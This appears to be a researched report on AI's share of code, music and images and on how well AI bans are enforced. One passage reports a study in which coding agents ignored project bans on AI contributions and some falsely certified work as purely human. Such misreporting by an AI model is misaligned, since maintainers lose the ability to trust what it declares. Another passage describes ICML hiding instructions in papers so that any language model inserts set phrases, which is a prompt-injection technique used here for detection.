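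At the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that American developers contributed to GitHub. The estimates were 24% for Germany, 23% for France, 22% for India, 15% for Russia and 12% for China. The Chinese figure is less certain because many programmers there use a different site, Gitee.

The final version, Daniotti (2026), appeared in *Science* in January. It uses a smaller sample of just over 30 million commits and puts the American share at 29%. It also compares the same developers before and after they took up AI. Going from no AI to 29% raised their commits by an estimated 3.6%, compared with 2.4% in the earlier version. Experienced developers accounted for all of this gain. Newcomers used AI for more of their code but showed no significant increase in output.

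The 3.6% increase in commits is small compared with the 29% share of functions written by AI. Most of those functions apparently replaced code that the same people would otherwise have written. The true gain may be larger, because errors in measuring AI use push the estimate down. Counting commits also doesn't measure the quality of the code. Still, the study suggests that AI's share of code is a poor measure of how much extra software is written. Its figures for AI use are also out of date, because its data end before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

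### What programmers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses to its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), but only about 14,400 people answered the question about their attitude to AI tools. Of those, 62% were favourable and about 21% unfavourable. The favourable share had dropped from 70% to 60% in the previous year's survey, according to Tech Brew (2025), so the decline seems to have stopped.

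Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The share of all programmers who use them daily must be lower, because this figure leaves out people who use neither. Respondents mostly use AI to generate code in areas they know well (67%) or to find bugs (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy or run live systems, where a mistake reaches customers at once.

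Agents account for much of the recent growth. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to a separate April survey used agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it, about half a normal working week.

Most programmers trust AI only under certain conditions. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trust it for many tasks that include important decisions. The survey shows very little about whether trust has grown since last year. Stack Overflow adds up every answer that expresses some trust and calls the total, 87%, a huge increase from 31%. But the 2025 survey asked about trust in AI's accuracy, while this year's answers include trusting output that is easy to verify, which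 even a sceptic who checks every line could choose.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) describes further problems with comparing years. In 2025 Stack Overflow asked respondents about AI in their "development process", and in 2026 about AI "in your role at work". A programmer who uses a chatbot only to write emails should answer no to the first question and yes to the second. Respondents also choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list. Programmers who take all their questions to a chatbot may never see the survey, so the results could understate AI use as easily as exaggerate it.

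### What "90% of our code" counts

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic published a filing in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the share was above 80% in May and in the low single digits in early 2025.

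These figures measure who produced the text of the code. Suppose an engineer spends a morning deciding how a payment system should work, Claude writes all 2,000 lines, and the engineer spends the afternoon checking them. Claude's share of the code is 100%, although the engineer did much of the work. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimates Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, a far lower figure.

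The amount of code is an even worse guide to how much work gets done. Between April and June, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was that AI had raised output about fourfold. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* called the real gain in productivity unclear. The next quarter, daily code per engineer rose to more than 45 times the 2024 level, which TecStudio presented as productivity.

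The 45-fold figure also seems inconsistent with the 90%. If people still wrote a tenth of that code, each engineer would be writing about 4.5 times as much by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Either Claude writes closer to 98% of the lines, or the two figures measure different things.

Other companies have made similar claims. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects. Daniotti considered the American share of 29% remarkably similar to what Microsoft and Amazon claimed. Both executives' figures are now old, and companies don't all count the same way. In 2024 Google's researchers divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by all the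 characters they typed or accepted, and got 50%. If a programmer types the first two letters of "return" and accepts a suggestion for the rest, that method counts the last four letters as AI-generated.

All of these companies sell AI tools, so they have a reason to publicise high numbers. Anthropic's engineers can also use its newest models first, and they know them better than outsiders do. A hospital's software department may write far less of its code with AI.

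### Why code has gone further

AI most clearly writes a larger share of code than of prose at Anthropic and in busy new projects, since no major newspaper or book publisher claims that AI writes 90% of its text. The comparison is less certain elsewhere. Graphite found that half of new web articles are AI-generated, but this is a stricter measure than the one behind the 72% of new projects, which includes any project with a single guidance file.

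The best explanation for the lead is that computers can test code in a way they can't test novels. As Robbes and colleagues describe, a coding agent runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes a change, and other software tries to build the program and runs its tests. Any errors go back to the model, which tries again until it marks the task as complete. For the museum's search box, one test might search for "vase" and check that the results contain every vase in the collection. If two are missing, the agent can find and correct the fault without the programmer's help.

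The survey answers fit this explanation, because programmers' most common condition for trusting AI is that its work is easy to check. A change in programming languages fits it too. Rust, whose compiler catches many mistakes before a program runs, appears in 10.5% of the new projects that use agents, against 5.3% of the older ones, while Java's share fell from 3.1% to 0.7%. Robbes and colleagues think Rust suits agents because it gives them detailed feedback, although part of the change may reflect what the new projects are for. But tests check only what somebody thought to test, so the search box could pass its tests by finding every vase and still let a stranger read the museum's membership list.

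Programmers may also be less attached to individual authorship than novelists, whose names are on the covers of their books. Programmers have always built on other people's libraries and copied answers from Stack Overflow, and several people may rewrite the same function over the years. The counts of AI text give this idea some support, because AI is common in web articles such as "10 best hiking boots" but regular columnists at big American newspapers hardly ever use it. Computers can't test either kind of writing for quality, so the difference must have another cause, and pride in authorship is a likely one. That pride varies among programmers too, since a few projects refuse AI code.

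Finally, users rarely see code. A player sees the mossy stone door but not the code that opens it, so a studio that uses AI for code risks fewer complaints than one that uses it for art. This probably matters less than testing does, because Anthropic's engineers read code as part of their job and still have Claude write most of their code.

### Can a game without AI art be AI-free?

Suppose two friends paint the art, record the music and write the dialogue for a game themselves, but an AI agent writes the code for the player's inventory. Steam probably wouldn't require a notice, but the Indie Game Awards presumably wouldn't accept the game. The game is AI-assisted because the agent's code ships with it, so advertising it as AI-free would be false.

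Even if the friends write every line themselves, the libraries they use may contain AI-written code. Robbes and colleagues traced commits to agents in about 21% of the older projects. If a game used 20 libraries, and each independently had a 21% chance of containing agent-written code, the chance that none did would be 0.79²⁰, or just under 1%. The real chance could be quite different, since developers don't pick libraries at random from GitHub. The friends could use versions from before 2021, which almost certainly contain no AI-written code, but they would miss years of bug and security fixes.

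A photographer's website raises the same problem. All the pictures and words may be hers, but an AI agent may have written the code for the menu and gallery. That code is part of the site, so it counts.

The photographer and the two friends can still honestly say that people made all the pictures, music and writing, because they made them themselves. They usually can't check whether people also wrote every line of code.

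## How much art and music is made with AI

Some streaming services now receive about as many AI-generated songs as other songs, but people rarely play them. Deezer, a French streaming service, says that on peak days in 2026 more than half of the tracks it received were fully AI-generated. Such tracks get 1% to 3% of its plays. There is less evidence on pictures, because illustrations, photographs and advertisements don't reach the public through a few large distributors.

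### What Deezer counts

Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) describes a detector that looks for signatures AI generators leave in the sound. It recognises music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, which can turn a one-sentence request into a finished song. Deezer's researchers say one kind of signature comes from the way a generator typically creates a compressed version of the song, then expands it into full sound by repeating the same operation many times. This leaves small, regularly spaced peaks in the sound's frequencies, which software can find even if listeners can't hear them.

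If Suno writes a song and a band then sings and plays it, the recording contains no such peaks. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that songs made with some AI help are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter*, 2026). Deezer's figures therefore cover only fully AI-generated music. They also miss some of this music, because uploaders can use special tools to strip the traces from a file, as Deezer admitted in Houghton (2026), *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*.

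| Date of Deezer's figures | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | More than 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

When Deezer introduced the detector in January 2025, it found only 10,000 AI-generated tracks a day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. As on Steam, AI seems to have greatly increased the supply without causing a large fall in the amount of other work. If 50,000 AI tracks a day were 34% of uploads in November 2025, about 97,000 other tracks arrived each day. The same calculation gives 94,000 for January 2026, and 90,000 for a day when 90,000 AI tracks are half of the total. The figures are rounded, so the small decline may not be real.

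### From uploads to plays

If AI-generated tracks make up half of uploads and get 1% to 3% of plays, their share of uploads is 17 to 50 times their share of plays. That ratio exaggerates how unpopular they are, because a day's uploads are all new, while people spread their listening over decades of music. New songs by human musicians also have to compete with that older music.

Comparing plays with the whole catalogue is fairer. *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) reports that tracks tagged as AI-generated make up 6.3% of the catalogue on Tidal, a smaller streaming service. If the figure for Deezer is similar, AI's share of the catalogue there is only about two to six times its share of plays.

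But many of those plays come from bots. Deezer judged up to 85% of plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of all plays, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. So about 920 of every 1,000 plays on Deezer are genuine. Between 10 and 30 of the 1,000 are of AI-generated tracks, and if 85% of these are fraudulent, only 1.5 to 4.5 are genuine. AI-generated music would then make up 0.2% to 0.5% of genuine plays, and its share of the catalogue would be 13 to 39 times that.

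Generated songs suit this kind of fraud well. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money among rights holders according to how often people play their songs. A fraudster who has bots play one song 100,000 times is fairly easy to catch, but playing 10,000 songs ten times each earns about the same and makes no song stand out. Before AI, it was hard to get 10,000 songs. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician with collecting more than $10 million by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. Deezer doesn't pay for plays it judges fraudulent. If it did, such plays of AI-generated tracks could take up to about 2.5% of the pool.

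Deezer also reduces genuine plays of AI-generated tracks by keeping them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Manuel Moussallam, who leads Deezer's research, told Michigan Public (2025) that the company did this partly to see how many people would choose such music unprompted. He had wondered whether it was a new niche genre or a taste among the young, but found mostly spam. However, the experiment measures what people look for, and most new songs by human musicians would also do badly if nobody recommended them.

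Deezer (2026) checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, and nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none, so many people evidently add AI-generated songs without knowing it.

Still, a subscriber needs only one AI-generated song to be counted. If each new subscriber brought 500 songs, and each song independently had a 0.17% chance of being AI-generated, about 57% of subscribers would have at least one. The true average is probably higher than 0.17%, since some people collect AI songs and others avoid them, but the 57% is still compatible with a very small share of listening.

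### Tidal, Spotify and the rest

Tidal's figures support Deezer's on uploads. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that 43% of the tracks Tidal received in the 90 days before its announcement of 24 November 2026 were wholly AI-generated, and that the share exceeded 60% on 6 November. Tidal reportedly uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, which makes the agreement between the two services' figures more convincing than if it had licensed Deezer's detector. Ircam Amplify puts its false positive rate below 0.02%, and even a rate of 1% would hardly change the 43%. However, distributors send the same tracks to many services, so Deezer and Tidal are partly counting the same songs.

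Tidal also said that 96% of the tracks it had tagged as AI-generated got no plays in the last three months. That figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for human-made tracks, many of which also go unplayed. The other 4%, roughly a million tracks, were played by people or bots. Tidal attributes 94% of the tagged tracks to Suno.

From 9 December 2026, Tidal plans to reject wholly AI-generated tracks and start deleting about 29 million of them, while still accepting AI-assisted music. Boles points out that Tidal will lose little, because nobody plays these songs and hardly anyone will miss them. If the ban leads distributors to stop sending such tracks, the AI-generated share that Tidal reports will fall even if people generate as many as before.

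Spotify's numbers are larger but less informative. In October 2026 it said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" and taken another 50 million out of recommendations. Giella described the 75 million as AI tracks, but Spotify's statement, as quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), says the company also looks for duplicates, artificially short tracks and manipulated search terms. People used these tactics before Suno existed. The 75 million is therefore a count of spam, and it's unknown how much of that is AI-generated.

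Labels on other services wouldn't produce a reliable count either. Spotify puts an "AI Persona" badge on artist profiles that may not represent a real person, and by default keeps those artists out of its recommendations. A real singer who releases generated songs under her own name might not get the badge. Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI use, and YouTube requires uploaders to disclose it. According to Houghton, a leaked report from one of the three largest record companies found that the same fully AI-generated release can be labelled on one service and not on another. Some of the unlabelled tracks had millions of plays.

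### Pictures for sale

Stock-image libraries sell ready-made pictures, such as a smiling nurse or a sunset, to designers and publishers who seldom care who made them. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) studied a large image marketplace that had begun to accept AI-generated pictures. Buyers had more choice, but sellers who used AI crowded out some of those who didn't. This is worse for human creators than the counts from Steam and Deezer suggest. The difference makes sense, because an AI-generated picture of a nurse can easily replace a photograph in a brochure, while fans of a particular band don't want a substitute.

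In a 2024 study, Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee analysed more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who took up image generators became about 25% more productive, and their works were about 50% more likely to be marked as a favourite each time someone viewed them. This suggests that viewers haven't always ignored AI pictures. However, the data come from artists who were already active on the site, and from the first year or so of popular image generators, when the pictures were still a novelty. They are weak evidence of how viewers respond to an account that posts 500 generated pictures a week in 2026.

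Clients have also hired fewer people to make pictures. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a finding that generative AI cut job postings for image creation on freelancing websites by 17%. Freelancers in artistic trades lost work and income after image generators appeared, even those with records of high-quality work. The 17% doesn't measure how many pictures are AI-generated, because a café owner who generates her own menu illustrations posts no job, and a designer who wins a job may generate the picture himself.

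The growing supply of AI images can affect artists who never open an image generator. One creative worker interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) pays for image sites that she uses for reference, and said she found "an abundance of AI artwork trying to pass as not-AI" there. An illustrator who unknowingly uses one of those pictures as a reference for a hand drawing has made an AI-touched work, at least on the broadest reading of the term.

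AI's share of advertising is especially hard to measure. An agency can generate 200 versions of one shoe advertisement and show each to a different group, while a rival spends far more on a single photograph that millions of people see. AI would then have made more than 99% of the images, but those images could account for only a small part of the spending or the views. The share of advertising images made with AI remains uncertain, and sales figures from companies that make advertising tools aren't enough to determine it.

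### Sketches and finished work

Surveys of musicians find much more AI use than Deezer's share of plays suggests. GEMA and SACEM, the main societies that collect songwriters' royalties in Germany and France, published a survey of more than 15,000 of their members in January 2024. About 35% had used AI in their musical work, as had 51% of those under 35. The shares are probably higher now, nearly three years later, but the survey doesn't measure how much AI is in the songs people hear.

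The clearest data on whether people use AI to plan visual work or to produce it comes from the games industry. AI users in the GDC survey were about four times as likely to use it for research or brainstorming as to generate assets. The survey covered programmers and managers as well as artists, so the ratio among illustrators could be quite different.

Netflix said in 2025 that its Argentine series *The Eternaut* included a shot of a collapsing building made with generative AI. That shot makes the series AI-assisted, although actors and crews filmed nearly all the rest. Much less is known about how often film workers use AI for finished shots, or only for storyboards, than about AI songs, which Deezer counts.

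People may use these tools without welcoming them. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh. Most used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. According to the study, the advantage they get from AI may not last. Suppose a freelancer charges $80 for a job that takes a day, and AI cuts the time to two hours. She gains until her clients try the same software, and then they may offer $20. The interviews aren't specifically about artists, but an illustrator paid by the picture faces the same problem.

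### A flood with a few hits

The streaming figures fit a split between music made with AI and music made without it better than the prediction that AI will be in nearly everything. Fully AI-generated songs make up about half of new uploads, but well under a tenth of Tidal's catalogue and probably less than 1% of genuine listening on Deezer.

The split could narrow quickly, though. One AI-generated song with ten million plays adds as much to AI's share of listening as a million songs with ten plays each, and the leaked record-company report shows that some AI-generated songs already have large audiences. Deezer's estimate of AI's share of plays rose from 0.5% to between 1% and 3% within a few months. The estimate has stayed in that range since, while daily uploads of AI-generated tracks have grown by half, but the share could have tripled without leaving the range. Streaming services' rules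 will also affect the split. If Spotify recommended AI artists by default, they would almost certainly get more plays.

Works that hardly anyone notices can also do harm collectively. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) found that large numbers of new AI titles reduce sales. Judge Chhabria was worried about this kind of market dilution.

The prediction is more plausible for AI-assisted work. A popular song may have a human singer, a chorus that a chatbot helped write and cover art that began as an AI-generated sketch. Deezer would count it as ordinary music, and Spotify lets artists mention AI in the credits but doesn't require it.

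## Whether a ban can be enforced

Tidal can refuse AI-generated songs because the generators leave traces in the sound, but most venues have weaker evidence. The best test of whether a ban still works in such cases comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. In 2026 its organisers randomly assigned about 1,900 reviewers to one of two rules, which either banned AI or allowed it for limited purposes. All of these reviewers were willing to accept either rule. The ban reduced AI use, but about half of the reviews written under it still showed signs of AI.

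### Signed declarations

The easiest way to enforce a ban is to ask people to sign a statement that they used no AI. This doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but it makes sure they know the rule. If other evidence turns up, the venue can act on the false statement, as the Indie Game Awards did with *Expedition 33*.

Nearly all the ICML reviewers under the ban had asked for it or agreed to it, and they saw a reminder on every paper. Even so, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of them admitted in an anonymous survey to using a language model. The true share is probably higher, because the survey left out reviewers the conference had already caught. Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

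NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, required authors in its position paper track to write the text substantially themselves and to declare any AI use. The track's chairs judged declarations "insufficient" because so many papers appeared to break the rule, so they turned to the detector Pangram. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions. In 22 of these, Pangram had flagged at least half of the paper, but its authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration.

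A declaration can also be false without the contributor knowing. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four coding agents tasks from open-source projects, about 30 of them from projects that ban AI contributions. No agent declined the work because of a ban unless prompted, and some ticked a box stating that the work was purely human. When a message quoted the ban and asked the agents to withdraw, the most compliant agent withdrew in 7 of 30 cases and the least compliant in none.

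The agents worked in a sandbox, so nobody received these contributions, and newer models may behave better. But a contributor who lets an agent fill in the form may never see the rule. Yang and colleagues conclude that a project that wants a ban needs a control outside the agent, such as required human review.

### What a detector's flag proves

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-made texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. An editor who sees a flag may conclude that the text is 99% certain to be AI-made. That is a mistake, because the answer also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all submissions that are AI-made. If the base rate is *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*, the chance that a flagged text is AI-made is

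*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to 10,000 submissions.

| Base rate | AI-made texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance that a flagged text is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,375 | 75 | 97% |
| 9% | 855 | 91 | 90% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The top row is close to the share of web pages that Visokay and colleagues found to contain AI text, and the middle row is close to the share Russell and colleagues found for American newspaper articles. A successful ban makes each flag less reliable. If a ban cuts a magazine's AI-made submissions from 9% to 1%, the share of writers flagged by the same detector who are innocent rises from about 10% to 51%.

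If a detector's false positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, 91% of its flags would be correct even at the lowest base rate. That may be good enough for an editor who quietly returns a story, since the writer can send it elsewhere. But about one in eleven of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong, which is too many for a public accusation or a ban on future submissions.

Other evidence can strengthen the case. Russell and colleagues found invented or false claims about eight times as often in articles labelled AI-generated as in those labelled human. If that ratio held for the magazine, and such claims were independent of the detector's mistakes, finding one in a flagged text would raise the probability that the text was AI-generated from 49% to about 89%. A flag from a second detector would add less, because both detectors may wrongly flag the same style of writing.

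### People who polish or translate

The best detectors now rarely flag purely human writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram flagged none of the human reviews from before ChatGPT, and GPTZero flagged 1%. Both detectors may flag other human writing more often, since they could have been trained on these reviews.

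The detectors did worse on human reviews that a language model had polished. Pangram classified 3.1% of these as AI and GPTZero 3.4%, although each also had a "mixed" category. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If people had written all of them and used AI only for polishing, an error rate of 3% would mean more than 2,250 wrongful accusations. The detector in *SnapJudge* (October 2026) made no errors on the unpolished human reviews in the same collection but often labelled the polished ones as AI.

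Suppose a reviewer has a chatbot polish her text, and the text is flagged as AI. Under a total ban the flag is correct, because she has broken the rule, but if the venue allows polishing, she has done nothing wrong. Total bans therefore have a practical advantage, since any reliable sign of AI is evidence of a violation.

People writing in a second language have more reason to use generative AI, but early detectors also often flagged work they had written themselves. In 2023, Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. Those detectors mostly measured how predictable the text was, and writers with small vocabularies tend to choose predictable words.

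Newer detectors that learn from examples probably treat non-native speakers' own English much more fairly, but the evidence on translation is mixed. Saha and colleagues found that detectors made similar errors on human reviews whether a language model had translated or polished them. In a small check by Russell and colleagues, Pangram still recognised news articles as human-written after machine translation. A researcher who drafts a review in Korean and has a chatbot translate it therefore still runs a greater risk of being flagged than a colleague who writes in English.

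The chairs at NeurIPS took precautions against such errors. They had Pangram judge passages of about 100 words, and rejected 77 papers because it flagged at least 90% of the passages, with no ordinary right of appeal. As a check, they had run Pangram's standard version on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and it flagged less than half of the text in each. If it flagged half or more of the text in over about 2% of ordinary human papers, it would be unlikely to do so in none of the 159.

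However, nobody had polished those papers with a chatbot. The chairs tested polishing on only ten passages, and although Pangram flagged none of them, its error rate could still be as high as one in four. Saha and colleagues think Pangram is unlikely to flag most of a paper that AI had only polished, provided Pangram's errors in different passages are independent. But an author's style could cause the same error throughout a paper. The chairs were probably right about nearly all the 77 papers, but they should have let the authors appeal, as they did for 123 other papers.

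### Hidden marks

Google's SynthID hides a mark in the output of AI generators. In pictures and sound, it makes changes too small for people to notice. In text, it influences the choice between words that would fit equally well, such as "big" and "large". It uses a secret key to score each candidate word and favours words with high scores. Someone with the key can then check whether a text contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce.

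Suppose, to simplify, that 50% of words score high in human text and 60% do in marked text. A human text of 400 words will usually have between 190 and 210 high-scoring words, so a marked text with 240 stands out clearly. In texts of 25 words, the average is 12 or 13 for human text and 15 for marked text. About one in five human texts of that length would reach 15 by chance, so a count of 15 is very weak evidence that a text is marked.

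A writer who edits a watermarked draft replaces some of the words that carry the watermark. A text without a watermark may still be AI-generated, because the watermark is there only if the generator's maker chose to add it.

ICML instead put an instruction in each paper, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Its organisers describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every match. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban.

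ICML's hidden phrases gave it very strong evidence against individual reviewers, catching 795 reviews by 506 people. The conference deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. But the method catches only careless reviewers, who give the paper to a model and copy out its answer, so it is a very poor way to estimate how many people broke the rule. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, while Pangram's results for a sample suggest that nearly half involved some AI.

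### Provenance records

C2PA is a standard for provenance records, developed by a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that supports it attaches a signed record to a file, stating what made the file and how later programs changed it. The signature covers both the record and a digital fingerprint of the picture, so software can tell if someone altered either one after signing. A newspaper's photo editor could use the record to confirm that a picture of a flood came from a camera and that the photographer only cropped it.

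A file's provenance record is easily lost in ordinary use, because many platforms discard it when they shrink or convert an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A missing record is weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated, because most photographs taken by people don't have one either. Text pasted into a submission form normally arrives without any record.

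These records are more useful for proving that a person made something than for catching AI. A photography contest can require a camera record with each entry. That would exclude honest photographers with older cameras, unless the contest also accepted original camera files.

### Drafts and questions

Authors who could appeal to NeurIPS had to share an online version history of their paper and identify a version from before they used AI, the version just after the AI's heaviest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work. An illustrator could similarly show sketches and layered files.

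An honest author who drafts on paper, or saves each version over the last, may have no version history to show. Even a full history can be unclear, since a paragraph that appears all at once could come from a chatbot or from the author's own notes. It is therefore fairer to tell people before they start work that they will have to provide drafts than to ask for drafts after a detector has flagged them. The NeurIPS chairs expect this kind of record to become a default requirement.

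Some venues question the author instead. Hora and Robbes recorded that the software project Ghostty tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI. A maintainer might ask why a new function checks a file's size before opening it, and a contributor who pasted in the code without reading it will struggle to answer.

Asking contributors to explain their code tests whether they understand it, not whether they wrote it. Someone who studied an AI agent's code could explain it well, while someone who wrote a function by hand last year may have forgotten the reason for it. Questioning therefore works much better for enforcing rules like LLVM's, which require contributors to understand what they submit, than for enforcing Gentoo's ban.

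### Why small contributions are hardest to police

Detectors, like hidden marks, work less well on short texts. When the NeurIPS chairs tested ten papers written by ChatGPT, Pangram flagged all of the text in passages of 250 to 350 words, but only 62% on average in passages of about 50 words. Pangram never flagged a passage when AI had written 20% or less of it.

Heavy editing mixes the choices of two people, or of a person and a model, in the same sentence. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the detector MELD flagged almost every review that a model had written, but only 39.5% of human-written reviews that a model had polished.

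AI-written code may leave nothing to detect. A three-line fix often has only one sensible form, so a person and an agent would write it identically. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) calls it "essentially impossible" to know from a project's files whether a programmer used a tool that completes lines as they type.

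For the smallest uses, a ban on all AI use depends almost entirely on people's honesty. GCC avoids much of this problem by accepting AI-written changes shorter than about 15 lines if the contributor labels them.

### What happened under bans

Among ICML reviewers assigned at random to one of two rules, Pangram detected signs of AI in 51.8% of the sampled reviews under the ban and 64.6% under the rule that allowed limited use, a reduction of about a fifth. Because the assignment was random, the ban very probably caused the difference.

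The effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. These reviewers were all willing to work under either rule, so the sample excluded people with the strongest views. Among reviewers who had chosen the ban, the AI detector Pangram classified 59% of reviews as human-written. The rule that allowed limited use was also hard to enforce. 36.5% of the reviewers under that rule admitted to at least one prohibited use, such as asking a model to identify a paper's weaknesses.

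In 2025, ICML banned all reviewers from using AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* reports that MELD flagged 35.5% of that year's reviews. MELD flags almost no reviews from before 2023, so this is good evidence that many reviewers broke the rule. But there was no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show how many more would have used AI without the ban.

The evidence from Wikipedia is more encouraging. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university classes write for the encyclopedia, used the AI-text detector Pangram to check 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them created before ChatGPT's release, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In the second half of 2025, the organisation began training students not to paste in chatbot text and emailing them automatically when Pangram flagged their work. The flagged share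 of students' contributions, which had peaked that spring, then fell to just above 10%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026).

Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the training and emails. Some students may also have started using AI in ways that Pangram misses, which the organisation says it cannot measure well. But the flagged share had risen steadily until the programme began, which makes coincidence less likely.

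Wiki Education also handles Pangram's flags well. Its staff take flagged text out of live articles and ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Students who can do this may put their text back. An honest student whom Pangram wrongly flags loses some time but isn't accused of cheating. The drawback is that accurate AI text can stay, so this approach protects readers from invented facts but doesn't fully enforce a ban.

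Much less is known about software. Yang and colleagues list the effect of AI policies on what people contribute as a subject for future research. A low number of visible agent traces in a project with a ban would not show that the ban works, because contributors have a reason not to label work done with agents.

### Plagiarism and doping

Supporters of bans can reply that many useful rules are badly enforced. Researchers estimated from an anonymous survey that about 44% of athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships had doped in the previous year, while tests there caught about 0.5%. Few people think sport should therefore allow doping. Universities also miss a lot of plagiarism and still forbid it.

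Many people obey such a rule even when nobody checks, which is one reason to keep it. Of the ICML reviewers who explained why they hadn't used AI, 61.7% mentioned the policy. The random assignment is stronger evidence that the policy had an effect, since reviewers who would have avoided AI anyway could still cite the policy as a respectable reason.

A rule can also make contributors responsible for whatever they submit. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found that 43.4% of 281 AI policies in open-source software do this. The most common penalties in these policies for bad AI contributions are closing them and blocking the people who sent them. Maintainers can reject a broken change without proving who or what wrote it. ICLR, another AI conference, holds authors responsible for false claims and invented references, whether or not a model produced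 them. But holding contributors responsible doesn't keep a flawless AI-written story out of a magazine that wants stories by people.

Finally, a venue can remove work after accepting it. Olympic officials have stripped dozens of medals after retesting stored samples with better methods. Wikipedia also has a quick-deletion rule for AI articles. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor argued that removing bogus content should take no longer than generating it. Removal works well for a web page or a prize, but less well for code that other programs depend on.

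AI use is usually harder to prove than doping or plagiarism, which seriously weakens the comparison. A laboratory can find a banned substance in a blood sample, and a teacher can put a copied essay next to the original. AI text usually has no original, so neither the accused writer nor the venue may have a way to prove whether she used AI. Some ICML survey respondents also argued that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The experiment contradicts the claim about bad actors, at least if the term means people who would otherwise have used AI. The claim about honest reviewers has some merit, because they give up a tool that most of its users said saved them time.

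### How to tell that a ban is failing

If an experiment like ICML's found that people under a ban used AI as much as everyone else, that would show the ban was failing. Most venues can't run such an experiment, but a magazine could have a few writers secretly submit AI-generated stories among human ones and see how many its editors accept. If the editors accepted them at the same rate as human stories, that would mean the checks add nothing, though the rule might still deter people from submitting such stories.

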